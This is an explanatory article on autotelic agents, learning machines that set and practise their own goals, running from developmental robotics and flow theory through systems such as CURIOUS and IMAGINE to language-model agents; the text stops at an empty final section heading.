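# Autotelic agents: machines that set their own goals, from developmental robotics to language models

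## What an autotelic agent is

An autotelic agent is a learning machine that sets its own goals and practises achieving them. The name combines the Greek words *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal), and it came into computing from psychology. Most early work was in developmental robotics, which uses robots to model how infants and children learn, and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. A child at play invents problems, such as balancing one block on another, and judges without help whether an attempt worked. Researchers who build autotelic agents want machines to acquire skills in a similar way, so that programmers don't have to list every skill beforehand. Since about 2023 they have also used language models to propose goals, judge success or act as the whole agent.

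### From rewards to goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, a program that controls something) interacts with an environment in small time steps. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and outputs an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function turns that change into a number, the reward. The rule that maps states to actions is called the policy. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to maximize the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses a simulated robot arm and a box. The state consists of the angles and velocities of the arm's joints and the position, rotation and velocity of the box. An action is four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to set the gap between its two fingers.

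Much of the field rests on what Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the reward hypothesis. As *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) quotes it, everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. A programmer usually writes that signal to describe a single task. A robot arm rewarded for lifting a box gets better at lifting it, but has no input through which anyone could ask it to do something else.

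A goal-conditioned policy takes the current goal as an input alongside the state. In the same state, the same network outputs one movement if the goal is a point at the edge of the table and another if the goal is a point in the air. For Andrychowicz and colleagues, a goal $g$ is a target position for the box, and the policy succeeds if the box lies within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of $g$. The reward is 0 at every step where the box is within that distance and −1 at every other step. Each target therefore has its own reward function, and one policy handles all the targets. But the designers decided what could count as a goal, and their training program drew a new target at random for each attempt.

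*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020; journal version 2022), removes the reward function from the formal statement of the reinforcement learning problem. This leaves the states, the actions, the starting conditions and the rules by which the environment changes, so the agent has to supply its own goals and rewards. The survey defines an autotelic agent as one that is intrinsically motivated and learns to represent, generate, select and solve its own problems. "Intrinsically motivated" means that a drive or a computed signal favours an activity for what happens in the agent, such as novelty or progress, rather than for an outside payoff.

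A goal in this framework has two parts, $g = (z_g, R_g)$. The first, $z_g$, is a compact description of the outcome, such as the coordinates where the cube should end up. The second, $R_g$, is a function that measures whether the agent has reached that outcome, or how close it came. The agent needs this function to learn, because without it no attempt could count as a success or a failure. A skill is a goal together with a policy that reaches it.

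In practice, researchers apply a looser standard than the four verbs in the definition suggest. Colas and colleagues count an architecture as autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if programmers have fixed the descriptions, the range of possible goals and the tests of success. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) uses the word for the capacity to generate, discover *or* select goals. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) requires only that a goal-conditioned agent in an environment without rewards can choose which goal to pursue.

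Under the lower bar, whether a system counts as autotelic can depend on where an observer draws the agent's boundary. If the random draw of targets in the box-moving experiment counted as part of the agent, the arm would minimally qualify, even though its movements would be the same. Colas and colleagues draw the boundary this way for Agent57, a program that picks a setting at the start of each training episode to balance outside rewards against intrinsic ones. Its developers never mention goals, but Agent57 becomes autotelic if one treats the setting as a goal and the picking as part of the agent. This puzzle is minor for a robot arm, but it will matter more for a language model surrounded by a good deal of other software.

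### Why following instructions is not enough

A goal-conditioned agent can be highly capable without being autotelic. If a person types "put the cylinder in the drawer", the person has generated and selected the goal, and the agent receives it as input. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) require an autotelic agent to set its own goals and learn to achieve them from its own learning signals. They compare instructed agents to a child whose tutor sets each learning goal step by step, and autotelic agents to a child in free play. They still want a teacher to be able to influence which goals an autotelic agent picks, as long as the agent makes the choice itself.

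An instructed agent that breaks its task into steps also produces goals that nobody dictated. These sub-goals are internal but not intrinsic, a distinction that *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2008) illustrates with a child who loves tennis, does not much like cycling, and cycles to the tennis court. The motive for the ride comes from inside the child, but it is extrinsic because the ride serves something else. Similarly, the agent comes up with its own sub-goals, but for the sake of the instruction.

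### The loop, with an arm and a cube

The full cycle is easiest to follow in *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018), which simulated a robot arm facing two cubes on a table. The arm's program can set itself four kinds of goal: reach a point with the gripper, push the first cube to a spot on the table, lift that cube to a point in space, or stack it on the second cube.

To start the round, the program picks a kind of goal, here pushing, and then draws a spot on the table at random. It does little goal generation, since the programmers wrote the four kinds by hand and the program only fills in the coordinates. When choosing among kinds, it favours those on which the arm's success rate has recently been changing (its learning progress), but it sometimes picks purely at random so that no kind drops out for good.

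Next, the policy network takes in the state, the target spot and a code for "pushing", and outputs arm movements until the attempt ends. A memory stores each step. The program then compares the cube's position with the target spot and computes the reward without a human grader, giving 0 for success and −1 otherwise.

Early in training nearly every attempt fails, and the program can learn little from an unbroken string of −1 rewards. Hindsight relabelling addresses this by replacing the original goal with one that the attempt achieved. If the target was to the left and the cube slid to the right, the program changes the goal to "cube at the spot where it stopped", recomputes the rewards and updates the policy on the result. CURIOUS swaps goals in this way with a probability of 80%. It also swaps in goals of a different kind, so that steps from a pushing attempt can train lifting. In a toy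 problem from Andrychowicz and colleagues, an agent has to turn one row of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time. A standard algorithm managed rows of up to 13 digits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

In the last step, the agent updates its estimate of its competence, which is its current probability of reaching a given kind of goal. In about one attempt in ten, CURIOUS switches off the random noise it otherwise adds for exploration and treats the attempt as a test. The estimate is the share of recent tests that succeeded, so seven successful pushes in a window of ten tests would give 0.7. The new estimate then influences the agent's next choice of goal.

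So the system learns both how to move the cube and how good it currently is at moving it, and it uses that competence estimate to choose what to practice. Without the estimate, the arm would still set goals and improve, but nothing it had learned would affect what it tried next. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017) describes the same cycle in general terms. Its experiments used a physical humanoid robot, with goal spaces of several hundred continuous dimensions, so the scheme is not confined to tabletop simulations.

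### Rewards for surprise and rewards for mastery

A machine can explore with no outside reward and still have no goals. Researchers divide intrinsic motivation into a knowledge-based kind, which concerns prediction, and a competence-based kind, which concerns control. In the simplest knowledge-based scheme that Oudeyer and Kaplan write down, the agent predicts what will happen next, and the reward is proportional to the error:

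$$r = C \cdot \lVert \text{predicted event} - \text{actual event} \rVert$$

Surprise pays. Other versions reward a fall in uncertainty, or predictions that improve. The competence-based schemes begin with a goal that the agent has set, and measure by how much the attempt missed it. One of them then rewards the reduction in that miss since the last attempt at the same goal:

$$r = C \cdot (\text{previous miss} - \text{current miss})$$

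The two can drive very different behaviour, because an agent can predict some things it cannot control, such as when a traffic light will turn green.

Knowledge-based and competence-based agents can look alike, though, and a video of an agent's behaviour would not settle which kind it was. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021), a robot arm driven by prediction error learned in a bin with two cubes. It soon pushed the cubes around, then used the bin's slanted walls to help pick them up. After roughly 25,000 episodes it lifted a cube reliably without the slopes, and after about 80,000 it began moving both cubes at once. By the classification of Colas and colleagues, the arm had not set itself the goal of lifting the red cube, though an onlooker might well say it had, because agents with only knowledge-based motivation do not represent goals. The researchers suspect that it lifted the cube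 because height created new prediction errors. Only competence-based agents are autotelic in the sense defined above.

The two kinds of motivation can complement each other. In *Functions and mechanisms of intrinsic motivations*, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) propose that animals might use knowledge-based mechanisms to discover which skills they can acquire, and competence-based mechanisms to decide which skill to train and when. An artificial agent could combine them in the same way.

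### Language models as agents

A language model is a neural network that predicts what is likely to come next in a text. Software produces an answer by sampling from those predictions piece by piece, as Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) explain in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. The model becomes an agent when a scaffold runs it in a loop. The scaffold is the software around the model that provides tools, memory and prompts to continue. In each cycle, the model's output names an action, the software executes it, and the result is added to the text that the model receives next. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent from a single prompt by this cycle of planning, acting, observing and repeating.

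That cycle covers only the middle of the autotelic loop. The goal usually comes from outside the agent. Users often specify it in ordinary language, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. In many such agents, the weights, which are the numbers training set in the model, do not change while the agent runs, so any learning has to happen elsewhere, for instance in notes.

Some researchers have studied what language-model agents do without a goal from the user. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told agents built on six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. In seven of 18 runs, the agents set up projects and pursued them over several cycles. One designed a search algorithm modelled on ant trails, with a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave coding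 agents a simulated body on an island with cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents built towers, and one arranged ten blocks as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them. After thirty hours on the island, agents generally did better than new agents on four tasks they hadn't been given during that time. The prompts in Szeider's experiment and in the main island runs encouraged exploration but didn't specify a project.

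These projects look like self-set goals, as the curious arm's lifting did. A language-model agent that invents a project may have all or only some of the loop's four parts: a goal with a usable test of success, a choice among alternatives, an estimate of competence that guides the choice, and learning that changes what the agent can do or attempts next.

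## How the word autotelic passed from psychology to robotics

"Autotelic" described activities for decades before anyone applied it to machines. T. S. Eliot used it in a 1923 essay, where he denied that literary criticism could be an end in itself. In 1960 the sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore and the philosopher Alan Ross Anderson published "Autotelic Folk Models", which described puzzles, games and art as ways to practise dealing with the world when nothing serious is at stake. By 1969 their rules for designing learning environments included an "autotelic principle", which called for activities that learners do for their own sake, without outside rewards or punishments. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi then built a theory of motivation around such activities, and roboticists took the word from him.

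### Flow

Csikszentmihalyi wanted to know why people put so much effort into activities that bring them little money or status. His graduate students gave a standard interview and questionnaire to 55 chess players and to 30 each of rock climbers, basketball players, modern dancers and composers. His book *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety* (1975) also covers surgeons. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, he called experiences that people seek for their own sake "autotelic", in contrast to "exotelic" activities done for a reward. He hoped that studying play would show how to make work more enjoyable.

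Climbers and composers described much the same state. Their attention narrowed to the task, they lost track of time and of themselves, they felt in control, and they stopped caring whether the activity would earn them anything. Csikszentmihalyi called this state flow and argued that it arises when a task's challenge matches a person's skill. A task far beyond a person's skill causes anxiety, and one far below it causes boredom. He traced the idea to playing chess as a ten-year-old during the Second World War. Games against very strong or very weak opponents were not much fun, but when he played someone near his own level, he forgot the war for hours.

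The match between challenge and skill doesn't last, because practice raises skill and the same challenge becomes dull. Anyone who wants to stay in flow has to keep finding harder things to do. The theory is useful to people who build learning machines because it describes a learner who moves on to harder tasks without a teacher.

The interviews are better evidence for what flow feels like than for what causes it. The researchers chose people who were already devoted to their activities and asked them to describe the experience. They did not vary the difficulty of tasks to see whether enjoyment followed. Much of the later work was also observational, as Steels noted in *The Architecture of Flow* (2004). A match between challenge and skill also cannot fully explain flow, because an easy task matches an unskilled person's ability and may still bore them. Later researchers therefore counted an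 experience as optimal only when its challenge and skill were both above the person's own averages.

Csikszentmihalyi's *Flow* (1990) describes flow activities as having goals, feedback, and rules that take skill to follow. The goals usually come with the activity, so an activity can be autotelic even if the person doing it made up none of them. A chess player, for example, takes the goal of checkmate from the rules of the game.

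The same book also applies the word to people. Someone with an "autotelic personality" finds flow easily, even in unpromising circumstances. Csikszentmihalyi describes an "autotelic self" that can create order out of chaos, and explains the term as meaning a self with self-contained goals, few of which come from outside. This is close to the later AI meaning, although for him such a person's goals still matter because they lead to enjoyment.

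### Steels's autotelic principle

Luc Steels, who directed the Sony Computer Science Laboratory in Paris, turned flow into a control rule for machines in "The Autotelic Principle" (2004). Robots of the time learned in stages that people arranged. A designer might show a robot simple shapes before complicated ones, gradually add memory, or reward the robot for touching an object before rewarding it for lifting it. Steels wanted the robot to manage this progression itself.

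His patent application, *Regulating the growth of complexity in developmental systems* (Steels, 2005), describes the procedure in detail. The designer first gives each component one or more challenge parameters, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that set how demanding its task is. For a component that moves objects, one parameter could be precision. At a low value the robot only has to push the object aside, while at a high value it has to put the object down in an exact spot. All parameters start at their lowest value.

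In what Steels calls the operation phase, the parameters stay fixed while the robot practises. Each component compares its actual performance $a$ with the demanded level $p$, in the simplest case by computing

$$m = 1 - |p - a|.$$

If the required precision is 0.6 and the arm achieves 0.4, the score is 0.8. When the gap exceeds a threshold, the component registers a failure and the system tries a repair, perhaps by learning a new visual category or adding memory. It makes one repair at a time, preferably retries the same input, and skips repairs that have already failed on that input.

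The shake-up phase begins once performance and skill have both levelled off. If performance is consistently high, the system labels the condition "boredom" and raises a challenge parameter. If performance is still poor and practice no longer helps, the system labels the condition "anxiety", goes back to its earlier settings if those worked better, and lowers a parameter. That parameter may belong to a component other than the one that failed. For example, if the arm can't handle the vision component's output, the vision component may have to simplify it. After the change, the robot returns to practice.

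The boredom step is essential because the score measures only how closely performance matches the demand. Without this step, a robot that attempted and achieved almost nothing could score perfectly forever. The simple version of flow theory has the same gap, and Steels closes it by disturbing any balance that has become stable.

"Boredom" and "anxiety" are names for patterns in the performance record, and the procedure doesn't require the robot to feel anything. Steels describes flow as a side effect of the design, with no causal role. In his design, though, the balance between challenge and skill has some influence on behaviour, since an agent may choose an action that is less useful for its current goal if the challenge better matches its skill.

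### What the rule was tried on

The patent application uses grasping as an illustration, but its most detailed example is a component that describes scenes in words. The component's seven challenge parameters include how many facts it must express at once and how many words it may use. Steels reports that cautious changes worked much better than drastic ones, but gives no measurements.

In *Language Emergence in a Population of Artificial Agents*, Cornudella and Poibeau (2015) gave the rule to ten software agents that began without any words. In each round, one agent described something in a scene of two objects and another had to work out what the description meant. At the first of four challenge levels, agents named only the type of object, such as a chair or a table. The next levels added properties such as colour and shape, and the fourth also allowed spatial relations such as "left of".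 Each agent tracked its confidence at a level, which a complete failure lowered four times as much as a complete success raised it. An agent counted as bored when its confidence and performance were high and stable, and it then moved up a level.

Across ten runs, the agents reached full confidence at the first level after about 2,000 interactions, at the second and third after about 5,500, and at all four by about 9,000. Whenever agents moved up a level, they had to agree on new words and word orders, so communication got worse for a while before becoming better than it had been.

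The experiment shows that agents can move on to harder tasks without an experimenter deciding when they are ready. But it had no comparison group that moved up on a fixed timetable or at random, so we can't tell whether balancing challenge and skill works better than simpler schedules. The designers also chose the levels of difficulty. An agent could decide how much of a scene to describe, but it couldn't choose to do something other than describe scenes.

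### From challenge levels to goals

A small group of researchers then developed the idea. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer worked at the laboratory Steels directed, and Steels says that discussions with Kaplan helped him refine his designs. In Kaplan and Oudeyer's *Motivational principles for visual know-how development*, an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, built up visual skills from scratch using only internal motivations that were independent of any particular task. In *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, Oudeyer and Kaplan proposed a drive that steers a robot towards situations where it is learning fastest.

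Like flow, this drive leads a robot toward tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible. Steels needed a designer to define difficulty in advance for each parameter, but a robot that tracks its own improvement can find these tasks without a predefined scale.

Kaplan and Oudeyer generally called their robots "intrinsically motivated". In *Intrinsically motivated machines*, they cite both Csikszentmihalyi and Steels, and complain that most work on such systems had ignored fifty years of psychology and sometimes reinvented its ideas. Psychologists such as Daniel Berlyne, for instance, had already observed that people find intermediate novelty the most rewarding. Kaplan and Oudeyer take their definition of an intrinsically motivated activity from psychology. It is an activity with no apparent reward except the activity itself, which is almost exactly what Csikszentmihalyi had meant by "autotelic".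 Since the old idea now had another common name, "autotelic" could perhaps take on a new meaning.

The new meaning came from the Flowers group at Inria, the French national computer science institute, where Oudeyer continued this research. In their survey, Colas and colleagues, including Oudeyer, proposed the adjective for agents that set their own goals, and derived it directly from the Greek. Steels had already used the phrase "autotelic agents" in 2004, and given the overlap of people, Colas and colleagues probably did not arrive at the word independently. Their definition requires agents to choose what to attempt, which differs from Steels's rule for adjusting how hard a task is.

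### Two meanings

The Greek roots of *autotelic* allow both the psychological sense, which concerns why someone does something, and the AI sense, which mainly concerns where the goal came from. In psychology, the "self" is the activity, which is its own end. Steels shifted it to the individual, using the word to mean that the driving force comes from the person or the system. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) take *autotelos* to mean "one's own goals", so the self is an agent and the end is whatever it sets out to achieve.

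The two senses often apply together, but either can apply without the other. A child who decides to build the tallest possible tower, just for fun, is autotelic in both.

A robot can play without an explicit goal. Kaplan and Oudeyer describe an experiment in which a four-legged robot spent about half a day on a play mat with some toys and a second robot. At first it moved at random. Then it went through phases of biting in all directions, looking around, barking and swatting. Later it concentrated on biting a toy elephant's ear, which it could actually bite, and on swatting a hanging toy, and finally on making sounds at the other robot, which imitated them. Nobody gave it a task or rewarded it from outside, so its activity was autotelic in the older sense, leaving aside whether the robot enjoyed anything. But its program only estimated which actions would most improve its predictions. Like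 the curious arm that learned to lift a cube, the robot represented no goals, so it was not an autotelic agent.

The reverse case is a self-set goal that serves something else. A climb is exotelic, for example, if the climber chooses a difficult route herself but only because reaching the top would attract a sponsor.

The agent that Teodorescu and colleagues built is a less clear-cut machine version. It acts in a simulated kitchen through text commands, and its goals are object descriptions that it tries to make appear in the text describing the room. It picks its goals from those it has already come across. Some are easy, such as getting water, and others are hard, such as turning water into ice or steam. The agent improved overall when it followed chains of goals at which it was moderately competent and then explored at random. It receives an internal reward for each goal it reaches, so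 one could say that it pursues water for its own sake. But getting water is useful in this design largely because it is a step towards making ice and steam. The agent would count as autotelic in the AI sense on either reading.

The survey's definition keeps part of the older meaning by requiring intrinsic motivation. In practice, this requirement does little to distinguish the two senses, because a designer can meet it with a computed signal that favours some goals over others.

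Recent papers use both senses. Teodorescu and colleagues use the AI sense for agents that set goals in language, although their own agent is a small network trained by reinforcement learning rather than a large language model. Cloos and colleagues, whose agents run on large language models, call the agents' activities autotelic because the agents seem to pursue them for their own sake. They also use the word for methods that let agents generate their own goals. It is clearer to call an activity autotelic when it is pursued for its own sake and an agent autotelic when it generates its own goals, because the two claims need different evidence. A complete record of an agent's prompts and outputs can show whether a user assigned a project. It is much harder to establish from that record that the agent pursued the project for its own sake, because a language model can write that it is building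 a tower for fun whatever produced the behaviour.

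## How agents represent goals and invent new ones in language

An agent can only set itself goals that it can represent, and researchers call the set of these goals its goal space. If a robot represents goals as positions on a table, it can pick a position that nobody has thought of, but it can't decide to put all the red blocks together.

### A description and a test

In the survey by Colas and colleagues, each goal pairs a description, $z_g$, with a test of success, $R_g$. In practice, an agent usually uses one function for all goals, $R(s \mid z_g)$, which takes the current state $s$ and the description as inputs. The agent can apply this function to any new description, but the resulting test is useful only if the function generalizes to that description.

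A goal can constrain the state tightly or loosely. Andrychowicz and colleagues treat each goal as a yes-or-no test of the state, $f_g(s) \in \{0, 1\}$. If the state is a point $(x, y)$, one goal might fix both coordinates, while another might require only $x = 3$, so any point on that vertical line counts as success.

Most of these tests use only a single state, so goals like "jump twice" are awkward to express. The survey lists such time-extended goals as an open challenge. Programmers can sometimes work around this by adding history to the state, such as what has changed since the attempt began.

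### Coordinates, images and sentences

Goals given as coordinates are the easiest to check. The test for the box on the table extends to any measurable features $\varphi(s)$ of the state. The agent succeeds if $D(\varphi(s), z_g) < \epsilon$, where $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Coordinates are precise, but a designer has to decide beforehand which features matter and find a way to measure them.

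With image goals, nobody has to list the features. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained a robot to make its camera view match a target picture. They used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can reconstruct an image from them. The reward is the negative distance between the compressed versions of the current image $s$ and the goal image $g$, $r = -\lVert e(s) - e(g) \rVert$. Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel works badly, because nearly identical arrangements of objects can produce very different pixels. The program sets itself a goal by drawing a new list of numbers from the distribution the network has learned. The method trained a physical robot without a hand-written reward.

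But an image specifies everything in view, including things that don't matter or that the agent can't change. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* points out that the colour of the sky should make no difference if the goal is to get to the garden. A network trained on past images also tends to produce goals that resemble them. Even these goals may be physically implausible or out of reach from the robot's starting position, a problem that *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) tries to fix.

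A goal expressed as a sentence can leave out irrelevant details. "Grow any plant" covers every state in which at least one plant has become bigger, wherever the plants are and whatever else is in the scene. Sentences can also express relations and sequences, such as sorting objects by size or opening one door after another. But they are less precise than coordinates and much harder to check. An agent can check a coordinate goal by subtracting two positions, while checking a sentence goal requires something that connects words to states of the world. Language also makes it easy to write down goals that are impossible or meaningless.

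Later work has tried to combine the wide range of goals that language can express with an exact test of each goal. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, then translated the resulting 98 games by hand into a small programming language. Each program takes a record of what a player did and outputs a score, so the same program describes the goal and tests for it. Words such as "then" and "until" let the programs describe sequences of events. The researchers also built a generator that wrote new games in this language. Raters scored the new games about as highly as human ones when their overall structure was similar, but found games with less familiar structures less human-like and less fun. Researchers still have to design the language and decide what its terms mean.

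### Learning from a missed goal

The choice of goal space also determines how easily an agent can use hindsight relabelling, which replaces a missed goal with one that the attempt achieved. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain that this is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not how the world responds to them. The agent can therefore learn from the same record under a different goal, provided its learning algorithm can use behaviour aimed at another goal. The agent also needs a mapping $m$ from any given state $s$ to a goal that the state satisfies, so that $f_{m(s)}(s) = 1$.

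This is trivial for coordinates, since $m(s)$ is the object's current position. For images, the agent can compress a picture from later in the same attempt. Nair and colleagues did this for half of the replacement goals and sampled the other half from their image model. If goals are logical formulas, as in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025), the program can use their structure to choose more informative replacements. If goals are sentences, something has to describe in words what the agent did. In early language-based systems, a simulated person did this.

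### The Vygotskian argument

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, argue that this other person matters for more than labelling. Earlier autotelic agents mostly followed the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described children developing through their own interactions with the physical world. The paper proposes adding the view of Lev Vygotsky, who held that many human mental abilities begin as interactions between people.

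Suppose a parent helps a child with a jigsaw puzzle and suggests finding the corner pieces first. Later the child may say the same thing aloud while working alone. Psychologists call this private speech. Over time it becomes shorter and quieter until it is silent, and it is then called inner speech. On Vygotsky's account, the child has taken over the parent's part in the conversation and can now give herself the help the parent used to give.

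An artificial agent could do something similar in two stages. It would first learn from people's language which behaviour goes with which description or instruction, and then learn to produce such language itself. This would let it describe and relabel its own attempts without help, and generate goal sentences without anyone suggesting what to try.

One argument for representing goals in language is that words can be recombined. An agent that has learned to grasp blue objects and put green objects on a table knows all the words in "put the blue object on the table", and may be able to do it without further training. Words also group situations that produce different images. An agent that seeks novelty in raw images could watch leaves moving in the wind forever, whereas a description might not mention the leaves. People also tend to describe what they consider worth doing. If an agent moves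 towards a cat, picks it up and changes the shadows on the floor, a person describing the scene will probably mention the cat rather than the shadows.

That last property can also hold an agent back. Colas and colleagues note that cultural support for the idea that the Sun goes around the Earth delayed acceptance of the alternative, and an agent that inherits people's interests could likewise ignore promising possibilities. The psychology is disputed too. Some theorists think language mainly communicates thoughts that people already have, and animals and infants can do a lot of thinking without it. But engineers can test whether the method helps machines without settling how children think, by comparing an agent that makes up its own goal sentences with one that doesn't.

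### IMAGINE

In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) built IMAGINE, an agent that invents new goals by recombining sentences it has heard.

IMAGINE acts in Playground, a two-dimensional simulated world where it can move around, pick things up and put them down. Each scene contains three objects from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. Animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows. A simple grammar built around the verbs "go", "grasp" and "grow" yields 256 achievable goals. The researchers held back 64 of these for testing, including every goal that names a plant to grow.

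At the start of an attempt, the agent picks a goal sentence, or a random list of numbers if it doesn't know any sentences yet. A simulated partner, which stands in for a caregiver, then provides the objects the goal requires and fills the remaining places in the scene with random ones. After the attempt, the partner describes what happened, for example "you grasp red cat". The agent removes "you" and adds "grasp red cat" to its list of known goals. The partner never gives a reward. Sigaud and colleagues point out that it deliberately gives descriptions instead of instructions, because parents often teach language that way.

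The agent also learns to judge success from the descriptions. The final state paired with "grasp red cat" becomes a positive example, and the same state paired with a known goal that the partner did not mention becomes a negative one. A neural network trained on these examples predicts whether a state satisfies a sentence. It checks each object separately and outputs success if any of them passes. For "grow" goals, it relies mostly on how much an object's size has changed since the start. This network is the agent's reward function. It is also used for hindsight relabelling, where it checks each remembered step against 40 candidate goals to look for one that fits.

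To invent goals, the program looks for known sentences that differ by only one word. If these include "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It can then turn two other known sentences, "grasp green tree" and "grasp red lamp", into the new goals "grow green tree" and "grow red lamp". The agent can achieve the first by bringing water to the tree, but the second is impossible because lamps don't grow. The agent may try both, since the program swaps words without checking whether the resulting goal is possible.

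The procedure produces 136 new sentences when applied to all the sentences the partner can say. Of these, 56 (41%) are achievable, although the paper reports 45%. The rest include "grow any sofa" and "grasp red blue thing". The achievable sentences cover all but eight of the test goals. IMAGINE can't produce those eight because they contain the word "flower", which the partner never uses, and it can only recombine words it already has.

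### What inventing goals added

Agents that invented goals succeeded on 76% of attempts at the test goals, compared with 51% for agents that did not, averaged over ten training runs each. Some of the gain came from learning how to grow plants. Before inventing goals about plants, agents brought them food and water equally often, as they would for animals. Once "grow green tree" became a goal, the reward function registered success only when the tree got bigger, so the agents learned to bring more water. Nobody had told them that plants could grow or corrected them for bringing food.

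The agents had invented and practised most of the test goals themselves, so the 76% does not measure how well they handled completely new tasks. A further experiment, which removed about half of the invented goals, showed that practice on the rest carried over to similar goals. The agents did about as well at growing plants they had not set as goals as at growing those they had, and better at both than agents that invented no goals.

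Colas and colleagues also varied the quality of the invented goals. A version that produced every test goal and no impossible ones did no better than word swapping. The procedure still worked when most of the invented goals were impossible. But when the researchers added many more nonsense sentences, the agents no longer did significantly better on the test goals than agents without invented goals. Sentences made entirely of random words didn't help either.

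Coming up with impossible goals such as "grow any lamp" led agents to bring food and water to furniture more often, which the researchers compare to a child trying to feed a doll. Agents with only achievable goals didn't show this increase. In Playground the effort was wasted, but an agent in an unfamiliar world can't know beforehand which odd experiments will fail.

Whether inventing goals helped also depended on how the agent processed the scene. When the researchers replaced the policy that handled each object separately with one that took in the whole scene at once, success fell to 15% with invented goals and 17% without them. An agent has to partly understand a new sentence before practicing it can help. In a separate test, the reward function of the object-by-object design scored 0.98 on familiar goals but only 0.64 on unfamiliar ones, where 1 means no false alarms and no missed successes.

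The agents needed less help from the partner if they could invent goals. When the partner was present for a random tenth of attempts, they did about as well as agents that always had the partner but did not invent goals. They did better still when the partner was there for the first tenth of training and then left. This fits the Vygotskian account of a learner who takes over what another person used to provide. However, the experiment reduced only how often the partner gave descriptions. The researchers still supplied the grammar and a neat list of each object's properties, and the scenes still contained whatever an invented goal required.

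### Discovery in a text world

IMAGINE had to connect sentences to objects in a simulated space. The kitchen agent of Teodorescu and colleagues avoids this problem because its world, ScienceWorld, consists of text, and the program only has to look for the exact words of the goal. Finding anything interesting is still hard, because the agent has about 800 possible actions at each step. An agent that acted at random for 800,000 steps never reached any of the hard goals, which require getting water first.

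The researchers list four ways to discover something new. An agent can miss its goal and learn from what it achieved instead, act randomly, continue exploring from where it ended up after an earlier goal, or combine known goals into new ones. They tested versions of the first three but not the last, so the study doesn't show whether IMAGINE's method would work in ScienceWorld. A simulated partner again did the relabelling, usually mentioning only outcomes on a list of 14 relevant goals. The scores below are averages over ten runs on those goals.

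| Version of the agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Basic agent | 71.9 |
| No relabelling by the partner | 4.2 |
| Partner mentions every outcome | 0 |
| Memory replays common goals more often than rare ones | 50.3 |
| Partner's goals plus 100 nonsense goals, all supplied from outside | 67.7 |
| Random actions after each goal | 80.2 |
| Chains of goals | 63.6 |
| Chains of goals and random actions | 77.8 |
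| The same, favouring goals of moderate competence | 87.3 |

Relabelling made by far the biggest difference, although the agent without it also had a simpler memory, which may explain part of the gap. The partner had to be selective too. When it mentioned everything, the agent collected around 50,000 goals, many of them about containers inside other containers, and almost never practised the 14 that counted toward its score. The agent may have learned other things that the score doesn't measure, but the result still supports the argument that other people's descriptions are useful partly because they leave things out.

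Nonsense goals did little harm to the ScienceWorld agent, but adding them to IMAGINE removed its advantage. One possible reason is that ScienceWorld checks goals by exact text matching, so the agent never gets a reward for a substance that doesn't exist. IMAGINE's learned reward function has to generalise to strange sentences and can do so incorrectly. The nonsense goals may also have led the ScienceWorld agent to vary its behaviour, which the partner could then relabel as something useful.

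The differences between the better agents are less certain, because results varied a lot between runs. An agent that happened to find water early had a large head start. The best version scored 76.4 on the hard goals (standard deviation 36.5), compared with 50.5 (standard deviation 47.5) for the basic agent. Its advantage came partly from how it chose among known goals, which is a separate problem from inventing new ones.

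### What replaced these systems

Researchers have since replaced most of the hand-built parts. Teodorescu and colleagues suggested using a pretrained language model to do the partner's job and propose unseen goals. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023) did both, using one model component to describe what the agent had achieved and another to generate goals. By 2025, language-model agents could write entire goals in ordinary language, although *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) notes that their software and instructions still constrain the goals they invent.

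In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) turned Playground into a text world called Little-Zoo, where the agent is a language model that keeps learning through reinforcement learning. *HERAKLES* (2025) assumes that some mechanism has already supplied both goals and reward functions, and studies how an agent can keep learning as the goals become more complex.

A pretrained model has already learned the word "flower" and that lamps don't grow, so it can avoid some of IMAGINE's limitations. But it can also propose goals that are much harder to check than making a tree grow.

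## Learning progress as the signal for choosing a goal

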